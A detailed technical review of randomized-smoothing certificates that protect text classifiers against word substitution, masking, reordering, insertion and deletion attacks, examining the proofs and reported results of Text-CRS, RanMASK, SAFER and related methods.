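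There seem to be at least two ways to repair the theorem. The defender could count each swap as the largest change in rank it causes for any entry, provided both lists have the same entries. Or all words in a group could share one fixed order, with any draw past the end returning the last word. The premise would then be true, but a single order can't put every word next to its own closest synonyms. SAFER avoids the problem because it compares the two words' actual noise lists without assuming how they are related. Zhang and colleagues have published their code, and if it builds the lists differently from the paper's description, the objection would have to be checked against those lists.

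### WordDP and CISS

The limit of e^ε per step comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about people. These techniques use random noise to ensure that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor. The staircase distribution originally served to add less noise for the same protection. WordDP, a 2021 method by Wang, Tang, Lou and Xiong, had already used differential privacy to certify against word substitution, treating a changed word like a changed personal record. According to Zhang and colleagues, it certifies the number of words swapped for synonyms and, like SAFER, gives all synonyms the same chance.

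CISS, the method of *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, uses a neural network called an encoder to turn the text into a point in a learned space, and adds Gaussian noise in that space. The certificate gives how far the point can move without changing the answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that this distance doesn't translate into a number of words. The same swap can move the point a long way in one text and hardly at all in another, depending on what the encoder has learned. CISS also uses interval bound propagation on the encoder, presumably to bound how far the permitted swaps can move the point. That would be enough to determine whether a text is safe from a given synonym list, but not how many swaps it can withstand.

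### Masking words instead of replacing them

All these methods assume that the attacker only uses replacements from the defender's list. But some attacks use a language model to suggest new replacements for each text, and others misspell words, such as "fo0tba1l" for "football". Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed the need for a list by hiding words. Their method, RanMASK, keeps k randomly chosen words from a text of m words and replaces the rest with a blank marker. BERT and similar models learn to fill in such blanks during their original training, so they handle the hidden words fairly well.

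If the attacker changes d words and the noise happens to hide all of them, the masked copy is exactly the same as it would have been without the attack. It makes no difference what the new words are. The total variation distance is therefore the probability that at least one changed word stays visible:

t = 1 − C(m − d, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of m. This certifies Hamming distance, so it covers any replacement of up to d words, but not insertions or deletions, which change the length of the text.

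In a 43-word news item, masking 90% of the words leaves four visible. If an attacker changes five of the 43 words, the probability that all four visible words are unchanged is 38/43 × 37/42 × 36/41 × 35/40, or about 0.60, so t is about 0.40. Label A keeps at least pA − t of the vote, so if pA is above 0.90, A keeps more than half and the text is safe.

Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of the AG News texts against any change of five words. On SST2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the figure was two words. Their base classifier was RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. News items can be classified by topic even under heavy masking because many of their words hint at the topic, whereas the sentiment of a review may depend on one word such as "love". With 90% of the words masked, accuracy on AG News was still 91.1%, but on SST2 it was 49.6%, no better than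 guessing.

However, the reported numbers of words seem to be one too high. The table compares some of the AG News results with the most that the method could certify for a 43-word text, even if pA were 1:

| Words masked | Accuracy | Changed words, as reported | Changed words, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 93.9% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |
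| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 12 |

With 40% of the words masked, a single changed word stays visible in 60% of the noisy copies. If the base classifier gets all of those wrong, label A has at most 40% of the vote, so no certificate is possible for even one changed word. The likely cause of any certificate reported at this masking rate is an error in the certification routine as Zeng and colleagues print it. The routine raises d, the number of changed words, by one until the condition fails, then returns the failing value instead of the one before. If the experiments used the same routine, the headline figures should be one word lower, at four words for AG News and one for SST2.

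Another doubt concerns a refinement by Zeng and colleagues, which makes the certificate easier to obtain by subtracting only β × t from pA instead of the whole of t. Among the copies in which a changed word is visible, β is the share that got answer A before the attack. Subtracting the whole of t assumes that the base classifier answered A on all of these copies and that the attack turns every one of those answers into an error. Some of the answers may already have been wrong, and the attack can't reduce the vote for A on those copies.

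This is correct if β is the right value for the words the attacker changes. But Zeng and colleagues estimated β by averaging over randomly chosen positions, found that it was close to pA, and then used the measured share of A votes instead. An attacker doesn't choose positions at random, and the most damaging words to change are those that make the classifier answer A whenever they are visible. For those words, β may be close to 1.

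In the example with 43 words and five changes, using pA for β lowers the required pA from 0.90 to 0.84. A text with pA = 0.85 would then get a certificate, even though changing the right five words could bring A's share down to 0.45. Finding the true worst case would mean searching all possible sets of positions, which may be why Zhang and colleagues call RanMASK's exact radius impractical to compute. Setting β to 1 avoids the search and gives a valid certificate, but certifies fewer texts.

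## How does shuffling words certify against reordering?

An attacker can also keep every word and change only the order. Against this, Zhang and colleagues use random shuffling as the noise. Their theorem gives the certified radius, measured in displacement (the total number of positions by which the words have moved), as

radius = λ (pA − pB)

where λ sets how far the noise can move a word. For example, a text of 50 words with λ = 25 and pA − pB = 0.9 has a radius of 22.5, which covers some reorderings and not others:

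| Edit to a 50-word text | Displacement | Within 22.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven separate swaps of neighbours | 22 | yes |
| Moving one word by 11 places | 22 | yes |
| Moving one word by 12 places | 24 | no |
| Moving the first word to the end | 98 | no |
| Reversing the text | 1,250 | no |

The radius can never exceed λ, even if pA is 1. It grows in proportion to pA − pB, so the number of samples hardly matters, unlike with Gaussian noise. For λ = 25, if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the radius is 24.997 instead of 25.

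### What one position costs

The proof treats the permutation matrix u as a list of n positions and adds an independent random number to each, drawn uniformly from −λ to λ. The noisy position of the word in slot 10 is equally likely to be anywhere in a window of width 2λ centred on 10. If the attacker moves this word to slot 11, its window shifts by one. The old and new windows overlap except for a strip of width 1 at each end, and each strip holds 1/(2λ) of its window's probability. The probability of any event, such as the base classifier outputting A, can therefore change by at most 1/(2λ).

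Zhang and colleagues derive the same limit with calculus by showing that the slope of the smoothed probability in each position is at most 1/(2λ). The changes from all the moves add up, so an attack with displacement D changes the probability of any answer by at most D/(2λ). By the total variation rule, pA − pB must exceed twice this amount, which is D/λ, and this gives the radius in the theorem.

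With λ = 25, each unit of displacement can change a class's probability by at most 0.02, and eleven neighbour swaps can change it by at most 0.44. If pA was 0.95 and pB was 0.05 before the swaps, pA is still at least 0.51 afterwards and pB is at most 0.49.

### The shuffle is not the noise in the proof

Zhang and colleagues divide the words into groups of equal length and shuffle the words within each group. Adding an independent random number to each word's position would not by itself produce a new word order, because it could send one word to position 3.7, another to 3.8 and a third to −2, while a classifier takes words in positions 1 to n. In a shuffle, the moves depend on each other, since a word can only move to a position that another word leaves. More importantly, the noise is not additive, because moving a word by one position doesn't necessarily shift the range of positions it can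 land in by one.

The paper also uses λ in two ways. In the passage with the theorem, each group has λ words, but in the experimental settings each group has 2λ words, where 2λ is n/4, n/2 or n. The instructions that Zhang and colleagues published with their code use the second meaning and give group lengths of 64, 128 and 256, so n must be 256. The radius then cannot exceed half the length of a group.

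The theorem fails under either meaning of λ if the groups are fixed blocks of neighbouring slots. Suppose the defender shuffles slots 1–25 and 26–50 of a 50-word review separately, and "dull" is in slot 25. The base classifier outputs "negative" if "dull" is in the first half of the text and "positive" if it isn't. "Dull" stays in the first half in every noisy copy, so pA is 1, and the radius is 12.5 or 25 depending on the meaning of λ. If an attacker swaps "dull" with the word in slot 26, every noisy copy has "dull" in the second half, and the smoothed classifier outputs "positive". This attack has a displacement of only 2, which is smaller than either radius.

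However, Zhang and colleagues describe groups of words drawn at random, not blocks of neighbouring words. If the defender draws the groups once and reuses them, the same counterexample works for any two neighbouring words in different groups. Drawing new groups for every noisy copy is safer because any two words sometimes share a group, but the proof doesn't cover this noise either.

To see why, suppose all the words in the text are different. In a noisy copy, the word from slot 3 may have moved to slot 40, the word from slot 40 to slot 17, and the word from slot 17 to slot 3. These three words form a loop. Every word belongs to exactly one loop, and a word that stays in place forms a loop by itself. Words trade places only within their group, so a loop can't be larger than its group.

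If the attacker swaps two words and the noise then puts them in different groups, their two loops join into one. In a group of L words, the loop of a given word is equally likely to have any length from 1 to L. The joined loop is therefore longer than L slightly more than half the time, and no noisy copy of the original text can contain such a loop. The overall chance of getting one after a single swap is

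(n − L)/(n − 1) × (L + 1)/(2L)

where the first factor is the chance that the two words are in different groups. For the two shorter group lengths in the code's instructions, with n = 256, this comes to:

| Group length | λ | Change in probability that the proof allows for one neighbour swap | Chance of a loop that is too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| 128 | 64 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

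This can make a certificate false. With groups of 64, suppose a base classifier answers A on three quarters of the arrangements without an overlong loop, spread evenly among them, and B on everything else. For the original text, pA is 0.75 and pB is 0.25, so the radius is 16, which should cover eight swaps of neighbouring words. But a single swap reduces A's share of the vote to about 0.75 × 0.62 = 0.46, and the smoothed answer changes to B.

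Displacement is also the wrong measure when groups are drawn at random. The draw ignores word positions, so the first word is as likely to share a group with the last word as with its neighbour. Swapping the first and last of 256 words has a displacement of 510, but it can change the vote no more than swapping two neighbours can.

Both counterexamples are unpublished and come from comparing the proof with the procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe. The instructions for the code give the length of the groups but don't explain how the code forms them. The base classifiers are also artificial. There is no obvious reason why a network trained on shuffled text would detect long loops, so the smoothed classifiers in the experiments may well be as stable as certified. But a certificate should hold for any base classifier, and this one doesn't when the groups are shorter than the text.

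### Jitter and sort

There is a simple noise that the proof does fit. The defender adds an independent random number between −λ and λ to each word's position and then sorts the words by the result. Here is one draw with λ = 2:

| Word | this | film | was | quite | dull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Random number | +1.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −1.7 | +0.2 |
| Sum | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 5.2 |

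Sorting by the sums gives "film quite this was dull".

The proof allows the base classifier to be any function of the noisy positions. Sorting the words and then classifying them is such a function, so the theorem holds for this noise without any change. The defender doesn't need to know the original order either. If a word has moved from slot 10 to slot 11, adding jitter to slot 11 produces exactly the shifted window that the proof assumes. (As with the counterexamples, applying the theorem to this noise is an argument made here, not a published result.)

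*Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only* (2017) already used this noise to shuffle sentences slightly while training a translation system, with random numbers between 0 and α. Only the width of the range matters, so α corresponds to 2λ. An α below 1 never changes the order, and a whole number α moves no word by more than α − 1 places. Facebook's file *HuBERT / fairseq /data /noising.py* implements the same noise and keeps the pieces of a split word together. Its default range is 0 to 3, or λ = 1.5, which is too small for a certificate from the theorem because the smallest possible reordering has a displacement of 2.

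We can also improve the radius slightly for this noise. The theorem adds up the costs of the separate moves, but the random numbers are independent, so the overlaps of the windows multiply, as the overlaps of the synonym lists do in SAFER. If word i moves by dᵢ positions, and no word moves by more than 2λ, the total variation distance before sorting is

t = 1 − (1 − d₁/2λ) × (1 − d₂/2λ) × … × (1 − dₙ/2λ)

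With λ = 25 and a gap of 0.9, this covers fourteen separate neighbour swaps instead of eleven. Sorting can hide differences between the two sets of noisy copies but not create them, so the true limit may be higher.

These certificates require a lot of noise. Two words that are d places apart come out in the wrong order with probability (1 − d/(2λ))²/2, for d < 2λ. With λ = 25, that probability is 48% for neighbours, 32% for words ten places apart and 2% for words 40 places apart. The base classifier can still distinguish the beginning of the text from the end, but it gets almost no information about which of two neighbouring words came first.

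With a gap of 0.9, even the smallest useful certificate, which covers a single swap of neighbouring words, requires a λ of about 2.2 under the theorem. At that λ, any two neighbouring words are in the wrong order in about 30% of the noisy copies. Covering a word moved from one end of a 50-word text to the other requires a λ of 109. The first and last words then change order in 30% of the copies, and the order of neighbouring words is practically random.

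### Shuffling the whole text

As λ grows, jitter and sort approaches a full shuffle, in which every order of the words is equally likely. With a full shuffle, we don't need a radius, because the original order doesn't affect the distribution of noisy copies. Rearranging a text beforehand only changes which shuffle leads to which result, and all shuffles are equally likely. For example, "Ann paid Ben" and "Ben paid Ann" both give the same six orders, each with probability 1/6.

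The total variation distance is therefore exactly 0 for every reordering. However, Zhang and colleagues still use the formula with λ for reordering, even at their strongest setting, where a group contains all 256 slots. The formula limits the radius to 128 at that setting, although the smoothed classifier is safe from every reordering, up to the largest possible displacement of 32,768.

*CERT-ED* also takes the formula literally, and as a result judges Text-CRS too harshly. It calculates that deleting l words from the front of a full text causes a displacement of 2l(n − l), and takes n as the largest possible radius for reordering. A single deletion exceeds this limit when n is above 2, so *CERT-ED* calls the deletion certificate vacuous for all longer texts. This objection fails because Text-CRS uses a full shuffle for deletion, so the displacement has no effect on the vote. The same calculation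 for insertion also relies on the distances between word vectors, which shuffling doesn't change.

With a full shuffle, an attacker can't force an abstention by reordering the words either, because the chance of abstaining is the same for every word order.

Without word order, the smoothed classifier is a bag-of-words model, whose answer depends only on which words are in the text and how often each occurs. If this is acceptable, the defender could get the same guarantee with much less computation by sorting the words alphabetically and running the classifier once. Every reordering of a text would then give the classifier the same input, without any random noise, sampling or risk of a false certificate. A full shuffle makes more sense when the defender is already drawing noisy copies, as for insertion and deletion.

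*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) covers the connection between smoothing and symmetry for graphs, point clouds and molecules, where some changes to the input should leave the answer alone or change it in a predictable way. Rotating a molecule, for instance, doesn't change its energy but rotates the forces on its atoms in the same way. Smoothing can give guarantees for such tasks with any model architecture, but only if the noise and the measure of how much the input has changed preserve the model's symmetries.

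Molecular tasks already have the symmetry, but shuffling a text imposes one that language doesn't have. For example, "Ann paid Ben" and "Ben paid Ann" describe different payments, but the certificate guarantees that both get the same label, even if the correct labels differ.

### What does a classifier lose without word order?

For topic and sentiment classification, the loss seems to be very small. Zhang and colleagues report the ordinary accuracy of their models with normal training and after training on fully shuffled texts:

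| Dataset | LSTM, normal | LSTM, shuffled | BERT, normal | BERT, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.8% | 91.4% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Amazon | 89.8% | 88.4% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| IMDB | 86.2% | 86.1% | 91.5% | 92.0% |

The largest drop is about 1.5 percentage points. The certified accuracies for reordering, which depend on the votes over shuffled copies, are similarly high.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the small effect, particularly on BERT, to the transformer architecture. BERT represents each word as a weighted sum of all the words in the text, so they expect the order to matter less. Their own attack results make this explanation doubtful. When they attacked the normally trained models by reordering a few consecutive words, BERT was more vulnerable than the LSTM on every dataset. On Amazon reviews, 5% of the attacks on BERT failed, compared with 54% on the LSTM. On IMDB the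 figures were 8% and 40%.

A more likely explanation is that these tasks hardly require word order. Most reviews contain enough positive or negative words to reveal the label in any order, and a news item about football can be recognised by its mentions of teams and goals. A model trained normally can still learn to rely on word order, which attackers exploit. Training on shuffled texts removes this reliance and barely lowers accuracy.

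Exceptions include "not good, actually bad" and "not bad, actually good", which use the same words to express opposite opinions. The accuracies above suggest that few reviews rely on word order alone to show which opinion they express.

Earlier work had raised doubts about how much language models use word order. *Out of Order* (2020) examined the question for language-understanding tasks. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) found that word order matters little for pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of general text. Its experiment reshuffled each sentence until no word was in its original place, optionally keeping some short phrases together. The shuffled sentences still keep a little local order, because some neighbouring words end up together again by chance. A full shuffle of a text without repeated words preserves slightly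 less than one neighbouring pair on average, whatever the length of the text.

More recently, Jina AI, a company that makes models that turn a whole text into one vector, compared "Berlin is the capital of Germany" with "the Germany Berlin is capital of". Its model gave the two a cosine similarity of 0.93. This is only one sentence and one model, but it fits the idea that word choice largely determines what a text seems to be about.

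The results for topics and sentiment do not carry over to tasks that turn on who did what to whom. In a paraphrase task, the classifier has to decide whether two sentences mean the same. In an inference task, it has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Consider two questions about whether one sentence follows from another:

| Premise | Proposed conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
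| Ann paid Ben | Ann paid Ben money | yes |
| Ann paid Ben | Ben paid Ann money | no |

The two questions contain exactly the same words, so a fully shuffled classifier has to give both the same answer and will get one of them wrong. On a test set of such pairs, its accuracy is 50% if it always answers, however good the base classifier is. Shuffling each sentence separately wouldn't help with this pair, though it would keep the premise apart from the conclusion.

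Weaker noise doesn't fully avoid the conflict. Swapping "Ann" and "Ben" in the conclusion moves each name two places, a total displacement of 4. Any valid certificate with a radius of 4 or more therefore forces the same answer to both questions, and the radius in the 50-word example is 22.5. For tasks like these, a larger certified radius isn't necessarily better, because it may include texts whose correct label is different. A defender would want to certify only the reorderings that keep the meaning, but displacement doesn't distinguish these from reorderings that change it.

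## How does Gaussian noise on word vectors certify against inserted words?

An attacker who inserts a word can pick any word, so the defender has no synonym list to draw noise from. Zhang and colleagues therefore certify against insertion in the space of word vectors. They make each noisy copy by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the n × d embedding matrix w and shuffling all its rows.

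Their Theorem 3 applies the result of Cohen and colleagues unchanged, treating the matrix as an image with n × d pixels. The smoothed answer stays the same if the L2 norm of the change in w is below the Gaussian radius. For example, the radius is 2.47 when σ = 1.5, pA = 0.95 and pB = 0.05.

### Noise in the empty slots

The proof depends on adding noise to the padding as well as to the words. If the defender left the padding at exactly zero, inserting a word into "this film was quite dull" would reduce the number of zero rows from two to one. A base classifier could count the zero rows and change its answer, and the original and altered texts would have no noisy copies in common. With noise on all seven rows, no row is exactly zero, and an insertion only shifts one row by the new word's vector.

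This makes short texts harder to classify. If n is 256, an average AG News item has 43 rows with words and 213 rows of pure noise, and the shuffle scatters the words among the noise. The defender also has to withhold the mask that software normally passes to BERT to mark the padding, because the mask would reveal how many words the text has. An insertion changes that number, and the noise on the word vectors doesn't hide it.

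### Why the two guarantees combine

An insertion changes both the word vectors and their order. If an attacker puts "sadly" at the front of "this film was quite dull", we can split the edit into two steps:

| Step | Text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | this film was quite dull pad pad | |
| 1 | this film was quite dull pad **sadly** | one row of w |
| 2 | **sadly** this film was quite dull pad | only the order |

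Step 1 replaces a row of zeros with the vector for "sadly". If that vector is shorter than the radius, the Gaussian certificate guarantees that label A still leads after step 1. Step 2 does not affect the vote because the noise includes a full shuffle.

Theorem 4 shows that if the smoothed classifier withstands a change to the vectors and a change to the order separately, it also withstands both together, provided the shuffle makes every order equally likely.

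Without that condition, two separate guarantees would not imply a joint one. Suppose label A has 80% of the vote between two labels, and each of two edits can lower its share by 20 percentage points. A still wins with 60% after either edit alone, but both together could reduce its share to 40%. A full shuffle avoids the problem because reordering the words does not lower A's share.

The defender receives only the rows in text order, not the two matrices. This makes no difference because every row gets the same kind of noise, so adding the noise before the shuffle gives the same distribution as adding it afterwards.

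A defender who wanted to keep some word order could use jitter and sort instead of a full shuffle, and subtract the loss from each step in turn from A's share of the vote. This argument is made here and is not a published result. With σ = 1.5 and pA = 0.99, inserting a word whose vector has length 1.2 leaves A with at least 94% of the vote in the Gaussian step. Moving that word to the front of a text with 50 slots can then lower A's share by up to 98/(2λ). Keeping the share above one half requires λ to be more than about 112, which makes the order of neighbouring words practically random anyway.

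### How many words does a radius cover?

If a text has enough padding to make room for an inserted word, the size of the insertion is the length of that word's vector. The total size of several insertions is the square root of the sum of their squared sizes, so inserting k words with vectors of length 1 gives a total size of √k.

The usual limit on the certified radius, about 3.8σ for 100,000 noisy copies, applies here too. Zhang and colleagues use σ = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for BERT, which limits the radius to 1.9, 3.8 and 5.7 respectively. For the LSTM they use 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which limits it to 0.38, 0.76 and 1.14.

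BERT stores one vector for each token in its vocabulary. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, measured these vectors and found a mean length of 0.95 for the hundred most common words. The mean rises to 1.45 for the rarest group in their table, which starts at the 5,000th most common word. If the noise goes onto these stored vectors, the ceilings translate into the following numbers of inserted words:

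| σ | Largest possible radius | Common words (length 0.95) | Rarer words (length 1.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 3.8 | 16 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 36 | 15 |

These are the most favourable cases, in which all 100,000 copies get the same label. With pA = 0.99 and σ = 1.5, the radius is 3.49, enough to certify against inserting 13 common words or 5 rarer ones.

A defender can certify against the insertion of any k tokens as long as k is below (R/L)², where R is the radius and L is the length of the longest vector in the embedding table. The defender can look up L because the vocabulary is finite, with 30,522 tokens in the BERT configuration published by MindNLP, an open-source library. Using the average length instead wouldn't give a guarantee, because an attacker can choose words with unusually long vectors.

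This count is in tokens, and one word can contain several tokens. luisto.fi's *Visualizing BERT's context-free embeddings* gives the example of "overbearing", which BERT splits into "over" and "bearing". Inserting this word changes two rows, so if each piece has a vector of length 1.2, the total size of the change is 1.7.

Common words, including "not", have the shortest vectors, so inserting them changes the input least. If the radius for "this film was good" is larger than the length of the vector for "not", the classifier must give "this film was not good" the same label. As with reordering, a larger radius can force a wrong answer.

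The LSTM uses GloVe vectors, which come from a published table based on how often words occur near each other. Zhang and colleagues don't report the lengths of these vectors. If a word's vector is longer than the highest ceiling of 1.14, the LSTM certificate can't cover even one insertion of that word into a padded text, however clear the vote. Each vector here has 300 numbers, so its length is below 1.14 only if the root-mean-square size of those numbers is below 0.066.

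### Distances to neighbouring words

Zhang and colleagues also explain the radius by measuring how far each of 65,713 words is from its closest neighbours in embedding space. For the LSTM, a radius of 0.2 covers about 7% of the three closest neighbours. For BERT, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of the five closest and 11% of the fifty closest. They present these percentages as the share of random insertions, drawn from those neighbours, that the model can withstand.

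However, the distance between neighbouring word vectors is the size of a substitution, not an insertion. If an attacker inserts "movie" beside "film", the vector for "movie" overwrites a row of padding, and the vector for "film" stays where it was. The size of the edit is therefore the full length of the vector for "movie", however close the two words are.

Li and colleagues found that in BERT's stored vectors, the average distance from a word to its five closest neighbours is 0.83 for the most common words and 1.34 for the rarest group. These distances are between 87% and 100% of the average vector length in each group. A word is therefore about as far from its neighbours as from the zero vector, so swapping it for a neighbour changes the input nearly as much as inserting a new word.

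But the same measurements are hard to reconcile with the percentages in Text-CRS. If the five closest neighbours are at an average distance of at most 1.34, a radius of 2 should cover most of them, but Text-CRS reports about half. Zhang and colleagues probably measured different vectors, so it is unclear where in BERT they add the noise.

### The vectors must not depend on context

The theorems treat an inserted word as a change to one row of w. This is correct only if each word's vector does not depend on the other words. As luisto.fi explains, BERT first looks up a fixed, "context-free" vector for each token, and twelve transformer blocks then revise these vectors based on the rest of the text.

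After this revision, a word no longer has a single vector. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) describes a word's context-free embedding as a point in space and its context-dependent embeddings as a cloud. The clouds differ in size, and Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* that a token's vectors vary more when their average is closer to the origin.

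If the defender added noise to the revised vectors, a single inserted word could move every vector. In a text of 200 words, moving each existing vector by 0.3 gives a total shift of √200 × 0.3, or 4.2, before counting the new word. This exceeds the radius of 3.49 for pA = 0.99 and σ = 1.5. The defender also wouldn't know in advance how far an attacker's word could move the other vectors so, as with CISS, the certificate could not be converted into a number of words.

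BERT's embedding layer, which comes before the transformer blocks, can cause a similar problem. In MindNLP's BERT code, this layer adds two vectors to each word vector, one for the word's position and one for which of two input texts the word belongs to. The layer then normalises the sum, rescaling its numbers to a standard average and spread. If the shuffle comes after this step, each row still contains information about its original position, so the shuffle doesn't hide the word order and an insertion changes every later row.

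| Where the noise and shuffle come in | Rows changed by inserting one word | Do the theorems translate into words? |
|---|---|---|
| On the stored word vectors, before BERT adds positions | the new word's row | yes |
| On the output of the whole embedding layer | the new word's row and all later ones | no |
| After one or more transformer blocks | potentially all rows | no |

Zhang and colleagues say they freeze BERT's pre-trained embedding layer, which outputs 768 "hidden features" for each token, and add the noise to its output. This description fits either of the first two rows of the table. The instructions published with their code use a separate version of the model, called "newbert", for insertion, but don't specify the layer that receives the noise.

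The distances to neighbouring words suggest that Zhang and colleagues do not add the noise to the stored word vectors, as do two other details. They measured 65,713 words, more than twice the number of tokens in BERT's vocabulary, so they must have built at least some of the vectors in another way. They also use values of σ five times as large for BERT as for the LSTM, and attribute this to the different dimensions and magnitudes of the embeddings. A stored BERT vector of length 1.2 has entries with a typical size of 0.043, so noise with σ = 1.5 would be about 35 times as large.

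Settling the matter would require checking the source code, and the answer affects how useful the certificate is. Normalisation gives a vector of 768 numbers a length of √768, or about 27.7, before the layer multiplies each number by a learned factor. Unless these factors shrink the vectors to about a fifth of that length, even the largest possible radius of 5.7 is too small to cover one word inserted into a padded text.

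### One noise for all four operations

Zhang and colleagues call the insertion certificate universal, because substitution, reordering and deletion also change only the vectors, their order or both. With context-free vectors and a full shuffle, the sizes are:

| Operation | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Substitution | distance between the old and new vectors |
| Reordering | 0 |
| Insertion, with padding to spare | length of the new vector |
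| Deletion from a text of at most n words | length of the deleted vector |

The total L2 size of changes in different rows is the square root of the sum of their squared sizes, so three substitutions at a distance of 1 each have a total size of √3, or about 1.73. The paper describes the size as the sum of the distances, which would be 3. Using the sum is safe because it is never smaller than the L2 size, but at the ceiling of 5.7 it would allow only five substitutions at a distance of 1 instead of 32.

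The certificate also covers mixed edits. If an attacker replaces two words at a distance of 1 each, inserts one word of length 1.2, deletes another of length 1.2 and rearranges the whole text, the size of the combined edit is at most √(1 + 1 + 1.44 + 1.44), or about 2.2. The other three kinds of noise in Text-CRS don't cover an edit like this. The Gaussian certificate also covers deletions from texts of more than n words, which don't fit the definition of deletion in Text-CRS. The size of such a deletion is the distance between the deleted vector and the one that moves into the last slot.

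Gaussian noise also handles substitutions without a synonym list, so it avoids the staircase certificate's problem with differing lists. The attacker may use any word or misspelling, as long as the total change in the vectors stays within the radius. A misspelled word probably breaks into several tokens, and then counts as a substitution plus one or more insertions. *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack* (2024) also treats substitutions as continuous changes to the embeddings, on the grounds that synonyms lie close together.

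### The cost of noise in hundreds of dimensions

Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of a vector's d numbers shifts the vector by about σ√d. For the LSTM, with d = 300 and σ = 0.3, this is about 5.2. For BERT, with d = 768 and σ = 1.5, it is about 42, but the certified radius is at most 5.7.

The base classifier can handle this noise better than the distances suggest, because most of the noise points in directions that don't matter for the label. Only the noise along the line between two known words makes them harder to tell apart, and its standard deviation is σ whatever the number of dimensions. But even that noise can make a single word hard to identify. If the two vectors are 1.2 apart and σ is 1.5, the best possible guess is right only 66% of the time.

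A classifier can still recognise the topic or sentiment of a text by combining weak evidence from many words. Averaging over 256 rows reduces the noise's standard deviation along any one direction from 1.5 to about 0.09. The average also includes rows that hold only padding, which weakens the combined evidence in short texts.

The reported accuracy losses are larger for the LSTM than for BERT. With the strongest noise, the LSTM's ordinary accuracy on Amazon reviews fell by about ten percentage points, to 79.5%. BERT lost only about 1.5 points on the same reviews and four on IMDB. These figures include the effect of three training aids, which Zhang and colleagues added because the models barely learned under strong noise without them.

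### The three training aids

The numbers in each dimension of the embeddings roughly follow a normal distribution whose mean isn't zero, so Zhang and colleagues give the noise in dimension i the same mean, μᵢ, instead of 0. The certificate remains valid because the shift is the same before and after an attack, so it cancels out. The shift doesn't increase the radius for a given pA and pB, so any benefit has to come from a base classifier that makes fewer mistakes. It isn't obvious why the shift should help, because it changes the mean of the noisy vectors from μᵢ to 2μᵢ, and a network could learn to subtract a constant by itself.

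For the LSTM, Zhang and colleagues also add a small encoder–decoder of two fully connected layers, which learns to turn the noisy vectors back into clean ones. It acts after the noise is added, so it counts as part of the base classifier and doesn't affect the proof. They report that it increases average accuracy by 10%. In their comparison, however, the shifted mean and the encoder–decoder together raised the LSTM's average ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points, from 79.2% to 84.1%. The 10% may refer to some other average.

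For BERT, they use a warm start, training the model with weak noise (σ = 0.1) and then continuing with strong noise. Without this step, BERT at σ = 1.5 had an accuracy of 50% on IMDB, no better than guessing between two labels, because training couldn't find a direction in which to improve. They report 84% with the warm start, but that is the certified accuracy in their main results, while the 50% seems to be ordinary accuracy. The ordinary accuracy with the warm start was 87.5%, so the like-for-like improvement was probably slightly larger than reported.

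## How does randomly deleting words certify against edits?

An attacker who deletes words has fewer options than one who inserts them, because only words already in the text can be deleted. The obvious noise is random deletion, which drops each word independently with the same probability p and gives the base classifier what is left. Text-CRS replaces the dropped words with padding and fully shuffles the text to hide where they were. Other methods remove the words and join the remaining text.

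### Removing words from the certified text

Suppose the defender certifies "this film was sadly quite dull" with p = 0.5, and the attacker deletes "quite". In half of the noisy copies of the full sentence, the noise has already deleted it. These copies have the same distribution as the noisy copies of the shortened sentence, because the noise acts on the other five words in the same way. The vote on the shortened sentence is therefore the vote on that half of the copies.

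If the attacker deletes k words, the copies that matter are those in which all k words have dropped out, and their share is p^k. In the worst case, every copy that did not get label A is among them. On the shortened text, B then has pB/p^k of the vote and A has (p^k − 1 + pA)/p^k. A stays ahead as long as

p^k > 1 + pB − pA

With p = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.02. Since 0.5⁵ is about 0.031 and 0.5⁶ is about 0.016, the prediction is certified against the deletion of any five words, but not six. Any given five words are all missing from about 3.1% of the original text's noisy copies. Even if these include all of the 1% labelled B, B gets only 32% of the vote on the shortened text. With six deletions, B could get 64% and win.

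If the condition fails, some base classifier with the same pA and pB loses its lead, except in very short texts, which have too few different noisy copies to split in every proportion. The length of the text doesn't appear in the condition.

The total variation rule would certify nothing here. Deleting one word at p = 0.5 gives a total variation distance of 0.5, so the gap between pA and pB would have to exceed 1. The rule doesn't use the fact that any noisy copy possible after deleting k words was already possible before, and that the deletion makes it more frequent by a factor of at most 1/p^k.

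### The deletion formula in Text-CRS

Zhang and colleagues use this noise with a different formula. Their Theorem 5 defines the radius as the largest δ for which

C(z_max, δ) ≤ pA/pB

where z_max is the largest z for which

C(n, z) p^z (1 − p)^(n−z) ≤ pB

The left-hand side of the second condition is the probability that the noise deletes exactly z of the n words. The certificate covers any number of deletions below the radius.

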